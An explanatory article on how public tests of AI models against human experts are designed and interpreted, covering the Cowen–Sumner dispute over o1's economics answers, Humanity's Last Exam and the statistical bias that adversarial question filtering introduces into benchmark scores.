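# Public tests of AI models against human experts, and what handpicked questions can show

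## What a public test of AI against experts consists of

In a public test of AI against experts, someone gives an AI model expert-level questions, publishes its answers or score, and reports how it did compared with people who know the subject. Newspapers, academics and bloggers have run such tests. The AI is nearly always a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. The text a user types in is the prompt, and the continuation is the answer. The tests range from a single question to exams with thousands, but the people who run them face the same few choices. A small case from economics in December 2024 involved all of these choices.

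### Cowen, Sumner and o1

Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes for the blog Marginal Revolution, praised OpenAI's model o1 from its launch in September 2024. OpenAI's *Tyler Cowen* (2024), part of the launch material, presented o1 as a series of models that spend more time thinking before they respond, and reported Cowen's view that, as far as he could tell, it had a good answer to any economics question. In December he published an essay that o1 had written for him on why inflation is so hard to predict, in Marginal Revolution's *o1 explains why you should not dismiss Fischer Black on money* (2024). Below the essay he added, "o1 is a very good economist. Try to stump it if you can."

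Scott Sumner, a monetary economist who taught for many years at Bentley, took him up on it on 9 December 2024, in a post on the economics site Econlib. He asked what happens to the quantities of oil consumed and produced if the price of oil rises while the market stays in equilibrium. The right answer depends on why the price rose. If buyers want more oil, both quantities go up. If supply has shrunk, both go down. They have to move together because equilibrium means they are equal. The model got this wrong. After repeated hints, it concluded that consumption would fall and production would rise with the market still in equilibrium, which is a contradiction.

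But Sumner could not find o1, so he used GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model from the same company, and said so. Readers then put the question to o1 and posted its answers, which were correct, in the comments. Sumner added an update saying that this was good to see.

That left the essay, which did come from o1. Cowen's prompt had asked for an essay on how macroeconomists find inflation so difficult to predict, and why this has made them reject monetarism (roughly, the view that the quantity of money drives the price level). Sumner marked three paragraphs of it and found most of the content empty or irrelevant. He objected that:

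- New technology, changes in union power, shifts in consumer behaviour and global supply chains do not make inflation harder to predict, though the essay lists them as if they did. He was not sure that inflation had become harder to predict at all.
- The essay dwells on central banks' huge asset purchases and leaves out what he considered the key point: central banks now pay interest on the reserves that banks hold with them, and interest rates have hit zero, and both have made the link between central bank money and the wider money supply far less stable.
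- Measures of the money stock were never dependable guides to inflation, whatever the textbooks say.
- The essay gives shifts in the velocity of money, shadow banking and global financial flows as three parallel causes of the money measures' erratic behaviour. Velocity is by definition the ratio of nominal income to money, V = PY/M, so the other two items are possible reasons for a change in velocity and do not belong beside it in a list.

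He concluded that o1 "is not a good economist". He rated the essay somewhat below the level of the New York Times and compared it to the work of a student who did not know the answer. He also acknowledged that o1 knew far more than he did.

In Marginal Revolution's *o1 is still doing well on monetary economics* (2024), Cowen argued that Sumner had graded the essay on the wrong issue. The prompt was about why inflation is hard to predict now, but Sumner had mostly attacked the idea that it has become harder to predict. Cowen said interest on reserves was a large one-time problem for forecasters that the research literature rightly plays down. He also wanted the essay compared with economists' own efforts on the subject, and by that standard he thought o1 beat both Sumner and Paul Krugman.

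Sumner's objection about velocity seems the most solid because it rests on a definition. His others depend at least partly on disputes within monetary economics in which he is himself a party. Two well-known economists read the same essay and reached opposite verdicts, and neither asked a third to grade it. OpenAI has long since superseded o1, so the exchange doesn't show what current models know about money. It is still a useful case because it is short and shows most of the ways a public test can go wrong.

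### The six choices

Anyone who runs a public test of AI against experts has to choose the questions, the human comparison, the AI system, the grading method, the wording of the claim and the amount of repetition. Many testers make some of these choices without noticing.

Sumner had good reason to expect his oil question to catch a careless answerer, since his best-known maxim is "never reason from a price change". Cowen's essay question had a different bias. Vaidas Urba, a commenter on Econlib, pointed out that it more or less asked for an editorial with a fixed conclusion. Urba rewrote it as a task for a seminar discussant, who would describe market monetarism (Sumner's own school), give the five best arguments on each side of the claim that events have refuted it, and then reach a verdict. Sumner said he could do much better than o1's answer, but that it was better than one would get from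 many economics students. He rated it considerably higher than the same model's earlier work on a related topic.

Nobody tested a human on either question, which matters most for the oil question. In Conversations with Tyler's *Scott Sumner on Monetary Rules, Blooming Late, and the Death of Cinema*, an interview Cowen recorded with him later that month, Sumner said he had seen prominent economists reason from a price change and had probably done it himself at various times. If professionals make this error too, a model making it is weak evidence that the model falls short of them. The case lacked a human baseline, meaning the score of stated people on the same questions under stated conditions. Sumner compared the essay with students, a newspaper and his own knowledge, while Cowen compared it with the published literature, and much of their disagreement comes from these different comparisons.

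Sumner made a mistake in his choice of system, though he was open about it. Model names are confusing, and the models can differ greatly. One commenter got the wrong answer to the oil question from o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, after a couple of seconds, and the right one from o1 after 16 seconds. Another found that Claude, a model from the rival company Anthropic, also got it wrong, but corrected its answer after he told it that it was reasoning from a price change.

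Sumner did all the grading himself, knowing that he was marking a machine's answers. This matters a lot for an essay on a contested subject, but hardly at all for the oil question, because anyone with an introductory textbook can check that answer.

A public test also includes a claim about what the evidence shows. Sumner's evidence supports the narrow claim that "this essay muddles velocity with its causes" much better than the broad claim that "o1 is not a good economist."

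The last choice is how many times to ask each question. Sumner reported a single conversation about oil. Urba asked GPT-4o, a larger version of the model Sumner had used, the question four times, with an added sentence warning against the fallacy. Three of the answers were perfect and the fourth was good.

### Why the same prompt can bring different answers

Urba had reason to ask more than once, because the same prompt can produce different answers. A language model builds its answer one small piece of text at a time. At each step it computes how likely every possible next piece is, and the software usually picks one at random according to those odds. Suppose that, after the oil question, the model has a 70% chance of opening with "It depends" and a 30% chance of opening with "Consumption falls", which is wrong. Then about three in ten people who type the identical prompt will see the bad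 opening, and most of them will probably get a bad answer, because the model continues from its own earlier words. A model like o1 writes out long working before it answers, which gives it a chance to recover from a poor start, but the working also varies from run to run.

There are also more ordinary causes. Companies update the model behind a product without changing its name, and a user's saved settings or earlier messages may go into the prompt along with the question.

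For these reasons, failing to reproduce a published mistake doesn't show that the report of it was false. *AI #95*, a newsletter of December 2024, mentions awful advice that ChatGPT gave Agnes Callard on how to keep a waffle iron from overflowing. The newsletter's writer put the question to GPT-4o and Claude, and both gave the sensible answer, which is to find the right amount of batter and then use a measuring cup. Both reports can be true, but they don't show how common the bad answer was.

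### Challenge sets and benchmarks

Sumner's two questions amount to a challenge set, a small group of questions put together to test or stump an AI model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It differs from a challenge set mainly in that whoever runs it settles the tasks and the scoring before seeing the answers and gives every model the same tasks, so that the models' scores can be compared. A benchmark result still needs a description of the system tested, because one model's score can vary with how much is spent on each task. On ARC, a benchmark of visual puzzles, *AI #95* lists three scores for o1: 25% at a cost of $1.50 per task, 31% at $2.50 and 32% at $3.80.

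An informal test can borrow some of this discipline. In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *AMA (Ask Machines Anything)*, the blogger invited readers to send in questions for Claude 4.6 Opus, which he described as the most capable model then sold to ordinary subscribers. He asked for real questions rather than trick ones, ideally ones that an hour of searching and some spreadsheet work would settle. He promised to take questions from at least twenty people if he could, and to show the first answer he got rather than ask in several ways and pick the best. Any follow-up would stay in the same visible conversation. He also disclosed a standing instruction in his settings that told the model to think hard and search the web if it might otherwise make something up.

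That fixes which system is tested and removes one easy way to make it look better than it is. However, the exercise has no human baseline, and its only measure of success is whether the person who asked was surprised. This suits its purpose of correcting people's impressions of what a paid model can do, but it can't produce a score.

### Existence claims and rate claims

A test can support two kinds of claim, which need different evidence. An existence claim is that a model can do something, or can fail to do it, at least once. "GPT-4o mini can give a self-contradictory answer to a question about supply and demand" is an existence claim, and Sumner's one conversation is enough to establish it.

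A rate claim is a claim about how often a model succeeds on a defined kind of task. One example is "GPT-4o, when warned about the fallacy, answers the oil question perfectly three times in four." Urba's four runs are weak evidence for this claim because, by the usual 95% standard, three successes in four tries are compatible with a long-run success rate from about 19% to about 99%. The claim also covers only one question. To estimate a rate for "questions in monetary economics", a tester would need to ask many questions and explain how they were chosen from all the questions one might ask.

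Most of the trouble comes from using a single answer as evidence of how well a model usually does. "o1 is a very good economist" and "o1 is not a good economist" are both, in effect, rate claims about how the model does across the range of questions economists get asked. Yet the challenge was to stump it, which takes only one question. If Sumner had found a question that o1 itself got wrong, he would have refuted Cowen's September remark about "any economics question", at least if taken literally. He would not have refuted the December claim, because very good economists also get things wrong. Similarly, one brilliant answer shows that a model can produce such an answer, but not how well it usually does.

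### The common forms

Most public tests against experts take one of five forms.

- School or professional exams: testers give a model a paper that human candidates sit, and compare its mark with theirs or with the pass mark.
- An expert's own list of questions: a specialist writes a few questions in a field they know well, puts them to a model and marks the answers, as Sumner did.
- Newspaper trials with judges: an editor sets a person and a model the same piece of work and asks judges to compare the results, preferably without telling them whose is whose.
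- Large exams by many specialists: organisers collect hard questions from experts in dozens of fields and score models on the whole set, as in Humanity's Last Exam.
- Unpublished research problems: researchers pose questions that they have answered but not yet published, as the mathematicians behind First Proof did, so that a model cannot have learned the answers from its training text.

An existing exam is attractive because it comes with human scores and a marking scheme, but these settle two of the six choices only if the testers mark as the examiners would. After o1 Pro, a more powerful version of o1, attempted the Putnam (a notoriously hard mathematics competition for undergraduates), one reader went through its answers and thought it had earned more than 80 of the 120 points. *AI #95* objects that Putnam marks depend on the reasoning, and it guesses that the true score was more like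 10.

An expert can write a list of questions quickly and include parts of the subject that no exam covers, but has to supply everything else the test needs. NMD Projects describes a classroom version for teams with an obscure specialty, such as motorcycle maintenance or the teams that beat the Celtics in the 1980s. The team asks a model five esoteric questions, the model asks the team five expert questions, and a scorekeeper counts each side's correct answers. This is fairer than most such contests because both sides have to answer questions. But the questions are different for each side, so the scores are not directly comparable, and with five questions a side, one lucky guess changes a score by 20 percentage points.

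## Choosing the questions

The meaning of a score depends on who picked the questions and what they knew about the model at the time. A tester can use a whole existing exam, use only its hardest questions, write questions that an expert expects the model to fail, or collect many questions and keep those that models have already failed. Roughly, each method's choice of questions depends more on the model's weaknesses than the one before. The more it does, the less a tester can infer from the score about the model's ordinary work.

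### A whole exam

Examiners write an exam to sort people. They cover a syllabus and mix easy questions with hard ones, so that weak candidates get some marks and strong candidates don't all get full marks. The Victorian Curriculum and Assessment Authority, which runs the school-leaving exams in the Australian state of Victoria, publishes how students answered each multiple-choice question. According to its *2025 VCE Economics external assessment report* (2026), 92% of students got the first question right, 79% the second and 75% the third.

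The main advantage of a whole exam is that the examiners wrote it for students, not language models. The model's mark supports the claim that it gets about that share of the marks on similar papers. Other people can also repeat the test. For the equivalent exam in New South Wales, the NSW Government's *Economics 2025 HSC exam pack* contains the paper, the marking guidelines and the markers' feedback on how students did.

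This claim covers less than readers tend to assume. A good mark in economics is a decent sign that a student can also follow a news story about interest rates, because teachers and employers have long experience of what students with good marks can do. That experience may not apply to a language model. The tester also chooses which exam to use. Someone who tries six exams and reports only the one the model failed has handpicked an example, even though examiners chose every question.

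### The hardest questions of an exam

Students in New South Wales take the Higher School Certificate (HSC) in year 12, their last year of school. In late October 2025, in the week that students sat the HSC economics exam, the Australian Financial Review, a business newspaper, tested AI and leading Australian economists on what Kinsella and Reti (2025), in *HSC 2025*, called the ten hardest questions. They also made a quiz for readers. They reported that the three-hour exam had challenged AI models and professional economists as well as students.

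This trial had two strengths that many public tests lack. The economists and the models answered the same questions, so there was a human baseline. The questions were also only days old, so the models could not have learned the answers in training.

The word "hardest" is ambiguous. It could mean that few students got the question right, that somebody read the paper and judged the question to be hard, or that the economists or the models got it wrong. Student results can hardly have been the measure, because the article came out within days of the exam and the Victorian figures for that year's exam didn't appear until 2026. So "hardest" was probably somebody's judgement. If that person was thinking about students, the choice doesn't obviously favour either the economists or the models, so comparing their scores is reasonable. If the person had first looked at one side's answers, the comparison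 would be biased against that side.

Choosing the hardest questions tends to select flawed ones, even when the choice is neutral. In an older column, *Ross Gittins reviews the HSC economics exam*, Gittins complained that in most years too many of the multiple-choice questions were ambiguous. He thought people who had studied economics at a higher level should avoid examining them closely, because school economics exists in its own simplified world. An ambiguous question looks hard because people who know the subject disagree about the answer. If 2 of the 40 questions on a paper are ambiguous and both are among the ten hardest, choosing those ten raises the share of ambiguous questions from 5% to 20%. An economist or a model may then lose marks for knowing complications that the syllabus leaves out.

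The results on the ten hardest questions show only how well these economists and these models did on those ten. A model's score on them is not its mark for the whole exam, because it might have got nearly all the other questions right.

### Questions an expert expects the model to fail

Sumner's oil question was of this kind. Experts are good at writing such questions because they know where students and colleagues go wrong, and in a few minutes they can often find a model's mistake that a general exam might miss. A failure supports an existence claim. A pass is also informative, perhaps more so than a pass on an average question, because an expert expected the model to fail.

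An expert can also measure how often a model fails on a suspected weakness by defining the weakness, asking many questions that target it and reporting all the answers. NPR, the American public radio network, did this with NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, started from researchers' worry that governments could get false stories into AI answers. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each one, the testers wrote a neutral question (did this happen?) and a leading question worded as if the story were true (why did this happen?). In one leading question, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

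In mid-July the testers put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. On average the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time, and all of them rejected the premise about the monastery. The AI summaries at the top of search pages left false stories unchallenged most often, ordinary search results did so less often, and the chatbots least often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's came in between.

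Google's spokesperson, Davis Thompson, said its products had performed well and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links. He also said the queries were "rare" and not representative of normal use. DuckDuckGo's spokesperson made a similar criticism.

NPR wanted to find out what happens when someone who has met a piece of propaganda asks a chatbot or a search engine about it. A random sample of everyday queries would be nearly useless for this, because it would contain almost no such questions. Google's objection that these queries are rare would be decisive if NPR had claimed to measure how often Google's summaries mislead people in general. Rare queries can also add up. If one query in a million were of this kind, a search engine that handled a billion queries a day would get a thousand of them daily. So the trial seems well suited to its purpose, and Google's objection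 mainly limits how far readers should generalize the result.

A stronger version of the objection concerns the mix of questions in the trial. Half of the 30 questions were leading, and NPR gave no evidence that half of real users ask leading questions. Suppose a tool fails on 10% of neutral questions and 40% of leading ones. Its failure rate would be 25% with NPR's even mix, but 13% if nine in ten real users asked neutrally. Reporting separate rates for the two kinds of question would solve this problem. The objection applies less to the ranking of the tools, because they all got the same questions, though people may well phrase things differently for a chatbot than for a search box.

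NPR's 30 questions are also now of little use for repeating the test. Google told NPR it had already updated some of the responses, and the failed queries NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary.

### Questions that models have already failed

NPR and NewsGuard wrote questions around a suspected weakness, but they did not try them out first and drop the ones that the chatbots handled well. Keeping only the questions that chosen models got wrong is called adversarial filtering. The best-known exam made this way is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the San Francisco non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in early 2025. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe how they made it.

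Humanity's Last Exam began with an open call to which anyone could submit a question, and anyone whose question was accepted could be a co-author of the paper. The prize money totaled $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries.

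The rules asked for original questions with a single short answer that specialists would accept and that nobody could quickly look up. The organisers did not allow open-ended questions or matters of opinion. About a quarter of the final questions are multiple-choice, and the rest are "exact-match", meaning that the model has to produce the answer itself. Each question then had to get through three stages:

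1. Software put it to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also to o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. An exact-match question went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses.
2. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the field scored the question and suggested improvements. Each question got between one and three of these reviews.
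3. The organisers and trained reviewers approved the final selection from the questions that had scored well.

The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts at the first stage, and about 13,000 questions got through it. About 6,000 of these became candidates after the expert reviews, according to the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE contributors. The final public set has 2,500 questions, and the organisers keep a private set to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public one.

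Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions in the public set. Biology and medicine make up 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, the humanities and social sciences together 9%, chemistry 7%, engineering 4% and everything else 9%. The emphasis on mathematics was deliberate, and it affects the overall score. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high setting, scored 13.4% overall on the text-only questions, but 18.6% in mathematics and 5.2% in the humanities. If all eight subject groups had counted equally, its overall score would have been about 10%.

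The release scores were very low:

| Model | Used in the filter? | First set (3,000 questions) | Final set (2,500 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.2% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | No | 9.4% | 8.5% |
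| o3-mini, high setting (text only) | No | not reported | 13.4% |

The two sets of scores come from two versions of the paper. Phan and colleagues first published results on 3,000 questions, then removed some after audits, error reports from the public and a check for answers that were easy to find online. The scores people usually quote, 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for o1, are for the smaller set of questions.

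The test's design led to low scores for the first four models in the table. If a model gave the same answers every time, it would score 0% on the exact-match questions, because the organisers had thrown out every such question that it got right. The models' actual scores come from answers that changed between runs, and from multiple-choice questions, where the rule let one model be right and where guessing sometimes works. Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design" and warn that small movements near zero are not strong evidence of progress. They chose not to filter again to remove questions that models got right the second time. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) also gives the filter as the reason the first results were so far below the scores above 90% that chatbots get on popular tests.

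GPT-4o scored 3% on expert-level questions, almost all of which it had already got wrong once. A summary that leaves out those earlier wrong answers is misleading.

However, the filter explains only part of the low scores. Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking were not used in the filter, yet Grok 2 scored only 3.0% and Gemini did worse than o1, which was used. If the filter had merely selected questions that exposed weaknesses particular to the models in it, outside models should have done much better. Their scores are still not reliable evidence of how hard the questions are, because language models learn from much of the same text and are likely to share many weaknesses.

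### Which questions survive

An economist who contributed to HLE described the experience in *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025). He often had to drop a question that several models got wrong because at least one got it right. The remaining questions are therefore ones that every model in the filter got wrong, which is a stricter condition than being hard for any one of them.

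His son suggested hyperfactorials. The hyperfactorial of a whole number n is 1¹ × 2² × 3³ × … × nⁿ, so for 4 it is 1 × 4 × 27 × 256 = 27,648, and for 5 it is 86,400,000. They found some fairly low numbers for which all the models gave wrong answers, but the human reviewers rejected the question as too simple. According to Economist Writing Every Day, the organisers excluded "simple trick questions", straightforward calculations and anything that ordinary people could easily answer, even if every model got them wrong.

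The organisers adopted this rule because a question that merely stumps models may not test any advanced knowledge, as Phan and colleagues note in their instructions to reviewers. But the rule means that HLE leaves out many questions that models get wrong and a patient person with a calculator would get right. A model could therefore score highly on HLE and still make silly mistakes on easy tasks.

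The line between a straightforward calculation and a worthy one is also not very sharp. *그 잘난 AI들도 못 푼다* (Park, 2026), a Korean newspaper report, quotes Haon Park, chief technology officer of AIM Intelligence, who contributed a discrete mathematics question that required complex calculation. He said that AI models follow steps similar to the correct solution but arrive at a different number. The hyperfactorial question seems to have exposed a similar weakness, but Haon Park's question was hard for people too.

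Demosthenes Patramanis, who teaches philosophy at Oxford, contributed two questions. In Wadham College's *Wadham lecturer's questions part of Humanity's Last Exam for AI* (2025), he explains that the aim was not to trick the AI with "weird phrasing", since a failure caused by obscure wording doesn't test a model's reasoning. His first question grew out of his doctoral research on Plato. None of the models he tried got it right, though some made progress toward the answer. None reasoned correctly on his second question. He had also worked for a year as an "AI trainer", so he presumably knew better than most philosophers where models go wrong.

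The historian Dan Cohen was less impressed. For *Asking Good Questions Is Harder Than Giving Great Answers* (Cohen, 2025), he took the history section of the 3,000-question version himself. The section had only 16 questions, compared with more than 1,200 in mathematics, and four of the 16 were about naval battles. He described others as long, winding narratives clearly meant to confuse an AI with masses of opaque terms. He got one question right (6%) and admitted that multiple choice had helped.

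Sixteen questions is a tiny sample, and Cohen skipped the classics section, which he said is largely history too. Still, the rules could explain his complaint. Each question needs one short answer that specialists accept and that a model can't easily find, and the displacement of a warship fits that much better than the causes of a revolution. In a section this small, a single contributor who liked ships could also have supplied all four naval questions. The winding narratives are harder to reconcile with Patramanis's account. Most likely, many contributors shared his scruples and some did not, and a filter that selects questions models get wrong couldn't separate deep questions from confusing ones. Human reviewers had to do that, and by Cohen's account they did not always succeed.

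Cohen's larger objection is that doctoral work in history depends more on asking distinctive questions than on answering them. One of his examples is a book that began by asking why concert audiences, once rowdy, fell silent. An exam made of closed questions, filtered or not, can't test the ability to ask questions like that. Phan and colleagues concede much of the point, saying that HLE tests structured academic problems rather than open-ended research.

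### Why filter at all

The argument for filtering is that a test every model passes can't show which models are better or whether they are improving. By the time HLE came out, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering dozens of academic subjects, which left little room to measure either.

If a share p of candidates gets a question right, two candidates picked at random will differ on it with probability 2p(1 − p). In the Victorian exam, that probability is about 15% for the first question, which 92% got right, and about 38% for the third, which 75% got right. The probability peaks at 50% when half the candidates get the question right, and falls to zero when everyone does. An examiner who wants to rank strong candidates is right to drop questions they all get right, and HLE's organisers did the same with models.

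But the formula also gives zero when every model fails, and HLE was close to that point at release. With the margins of error in the peer-reviewed paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 3.3% and 4.9% and Gemini 1.5 Pro between 3.8% and 5.4%, so the exam could not rank them. The organisers were betting that later models would score high enough for the questions to separate them. This worked, and newer models were soon scoring several times higher.

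Filtering therefore makes sense for tracking progress, where the differences between scores matter more than their level. It is a poor way to measure how good a model is at hard academic questions in general, because it discards the evidence needed to judge that. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, of which about 57,000 did not lead to a question that went forward for review, presumably in most cases because at least one model answered correctly. Some were repeated tries at the same question, and others were probably too easy to be of interest. Even so, the models' record on all 70,000 would have been a better guide to what they could do at the end of 2024 than their scores on the 2,500 questions that were kept.

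## How selection changes the score

How far a filter lowers a model's score depends on how consistently the model fails. This is clearest with invented numbers, because the model's true ability is then known.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 1,000 questions. The model has a 95% chance of answering 600 of them correctly, a 50% chance on another 200 and a 5% chance on the last 200. Its true average is 0.6 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 68%. The tester runs the model once on every question, keeps the ones it got wrong, and later reruns it on those.

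| Chance of a right answer | Questions | Expected number kept | Expected right on the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 30 | 28.5 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| 5% | 200 | 190 | 9.5 |
| All questions | 1,000 | 320 | 88 |

The recorded score on the 320 kept questions is 0% because the tester kept only questions the model got wrong. On the second run, the same model gets about 88 of them right, or 27.5%, which is still far below 68%.

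The general formula is short. Let p be the model's chance on a question. The question enters the kept set with probability 1 − p. If the two runs are independent, it enters the kept set and then gets a right answer with probability p(1 − p). Writing E for the average over all the original questions, the expected score on the second run is

E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p],

which here is 0.088 / 0.32 = 27.5%. If μ is the model's true average and σ² is the variance of p across the questions, then E[p²] = μ² + σ², and the formula becomes

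μ − σ² / (1 − μ).

So the filter lowers the model's score by σ² / (1 − μ), which in the example is 0.1296 / 0.32, or 40.5 percentage points. If the model had a 68% chance of getting each question right, the variance would be zero. All its failures would be due to chance, and it would score 68% on the second run. If it always got the same 680 questions right and the same 320 wrong, it would score 0% on the second run.

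The rise from 0% to 27.5% is regression to the mean, which is the tendency of an extreme result to move back towards the usual level when a test is repeated. The model can get a question wrong because the question is hard or because of bad luck, and only the difficulty carries over to the next run. The kept set contains 30 questions that the model nearly always gets right. A tester who publishes a list of failures and tries them again six months later should therefore expect some to disappear even if the company hasn't changed the model. Filtering twice reduces the effect. If the tester kept only the questions that the model failed on two separate runs, about 232 would remain, and the model would score about 15% on a third run.

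### Other models on the same questions

Now suppose a second model is just as good on average, but its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's. The 320 kept questions are an ordinary sample for this model, so it scores 68%. Anyone who compared the two models on the kept set would conclude that the second was more than twice as good.

At the other extreme, a model with exactly the same chances as the first on every question would score 27.5%, like the first model on its second run. Real models presumably fall in between. If q is the second model's chance on a question, its expected score on the kept set is its own true average minus Cov(p, q) / (1 − μ). The covariance is large when the two models find the same questions hard. If it is half as large as the variance of p in the example, an equally good second model scores about 48%. With the same covariance, a worse model with a true average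 of 58% scores about 38%, which is 10 points above the first model even though its true average is 10 points lower.

### The rebound in Humanity's Last Exam

The filter models in Humanity's Last Exam rebounded much less than the model in the worked example, scoring between 3% and 9% on the first public set. Phan and colleagues attribute the rebound to "inherent noise in model inference".

Guessing alone could account for much of this. A fifth of the first public set was multiple-choice, with at least five options per question, so a model that guessed those at random and got everything else wrong would score up to 4%. GPT-4o scored 3.3%. The organisers also set the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, to zero wherever they could. If the filter ran with the same setting, the models would mostly have repeated their earlier answers. Some of the rebound may also come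 from marking errors. The instructions to reviewers warned that the automatic marking sometimes failed to recognise a right answer, so a question that a model had answered correctly could get through the filter and count as a success later.

Separating these causes would require each filter model's answer to each question on both occasions. A database at Stanford's AIMS Lab has question-by-question results on the exam by Phan and colleagues, covering 1,792 questions and 19 systems, but it includes none of the filter models. It has results for only 39% of the system-question pairs. The systems' averages, which range from 0% to 52%, therefore come from different sets of questions, so even comparing these systems with each other is risky.

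### Research on filtered tests

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) accepted that models were scoring too close to the maximum on standard language benchmarks, but argued that collecting questions that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for making a useful benchmark. They pointed out that any model that makes mistakes would fail a test made up entirely of those mistakes.

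They worried mainly about incentives. On a filtered test, a new model can outscore the filter model by making fewer errors or merely by making different ones, because the test leaves out the questions that would expose the new errors. A developer could even seek different errors deliberately by training the new model on text that the filter model had never seen. The 58% model above shows how well this could work.

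They also objected that filtering removes questions that test skills the filter model has already mastered. In the worked example, questions that the model nearly always gets right make up 60% of the original set but only 9% of the kept set. If a later version lost those skills completely and stayed the same otherwise, its score would fall from 68% to 11% on the original set and from 27.5% to 19% on the kept set.

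Bowman and Dahl did see a use for searching for failures. They suggested competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid questions that stump each of several systems. This seems right to me, because a published list of three failures would look the same whether it took five tries or 5,000 to find them.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured these effects. Bowman was one of them, so the two papers are not fully independent. The team took four existing datasets. Two of them, MNLI and SNLI, ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. They filtered each dataset with 18 language models, one at a time, and then tested all 18 models on what was left. The filtering procedure, AFLite,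 works as follows:

1. The filter model turns each question into a list of numbers that represents it.
2. Many simple classifiers learn to predict the answers from these numbers, each from a different random part of the training questions.
3. The procedure deletes every test question that more than a set share of the classifiers get right.
4. It repeats the last two steps until few questions are left to delete.

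On the full MNLI set, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After the questions were filtered with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would have given about 33%. The ranking also depended on which model did the filtering. A model tested on questions filtered with its own base model fell several places in almost every case and never rose. Filtering distorted the ranking less on the two common-sense datasets, where stronger models still tended to rank higher.

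Some of this instability is to be expected from any very hard test. When all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few questions can decide a model's rank. Phang and colleagues make this point, and they don't conclude that filtering is useless. But the test's difficulty doesn't explain why models did especially badly on questions filtered with their own base model.

A similar pattern appears in ANLI, a dataset of questions people wrote to fool a particular model. In the second and third rounds, the writers targeted RoBERTa-Large. On those questions, most models scored about as well as guessing and the largest DeBERTa models scored better, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly worse than guessing.

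Filtering also selected questions that people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI question, and the stronger the filter model, the less they agreed on the questions that remained. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were hard, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Wrong labels are a particular problem because a good model is marked wrong on those questions almost every time. If 20 of the 1,000 questions in the worked example had a wrong official answer, nearly all 20 would remain after filtering, and their share would rise from 2% to about 6%. If the filter kept only 5% of the correctly labelled questions, that share would be about 29%.

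The models in this study had at most 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the team trained them specifically for each task. The exact figures probably don't carry over to modern chatbots, but the direction of the bias should, because it follows from the arithmetic.

### Ways to reduce the bias

Testers can filter questions with one group of models and report scores only for another. Phang and colleagues advise against using the filter models to measure how hard a set is. Outside models still lose points wherever they share the filter models' weaknesses, and models closely related to a filter model will probably lose the most. Using several very different filter models would spread the penalty more evenly, but it would cost more and still favour questions that people disagree about.

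Publishing the unfiltered pool is better because anyone can then work out the model's score on it. If rerunning the whole pool is too expensive, they can estimate that score by rerunning the kept questions and a random sample of the discarded ones. In the worked example, the model scores 27.5% on a second run of the 320 kept questions and would score about 87% on the 680 discarded ones. Weighting the two scores by their shares of the pool gives 0.32 × 27.5% + 0.68 × 87% ≈ 68%, the true average.

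If the aim is only to rank models, testers can choose questions on which the models disagree. The first model has a true average of 68%, and the model that beat it on the kept set has a true average of 58%. Of all 1,000 questions, only the first model would be right on about 221, and only the other would be right on about 121. That difference of 100 questions matches the 10-point difference in their true averages. This holds however much their errors overlap, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference.

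Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* to compare nine language models, from simple counts of word sequences to GPT-2. They asked 100 native English speakers which of two sentences they would be more likely to come across, and checked whether each model favoured the same one. With random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models mostly agreed, and the team found no significant differences in how well they matched people's choices. The team then searched for pairs on which two models disagreed. In one pair, GPT-2 favoured "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" over "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". Another model, ELECTRA, favoured the sentence about rust, as did all ten people who saw the pair. Across the pairs chosen this way, many differences between models were significant,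 and GPT-2 did better than every model except RoBERTa.

The method doesn't favor any model, since any of them could turn out to be wrong. However, the resulting scores are weak evidence of general ability, and the test misses any mistake that all the models share.

### Selected successes

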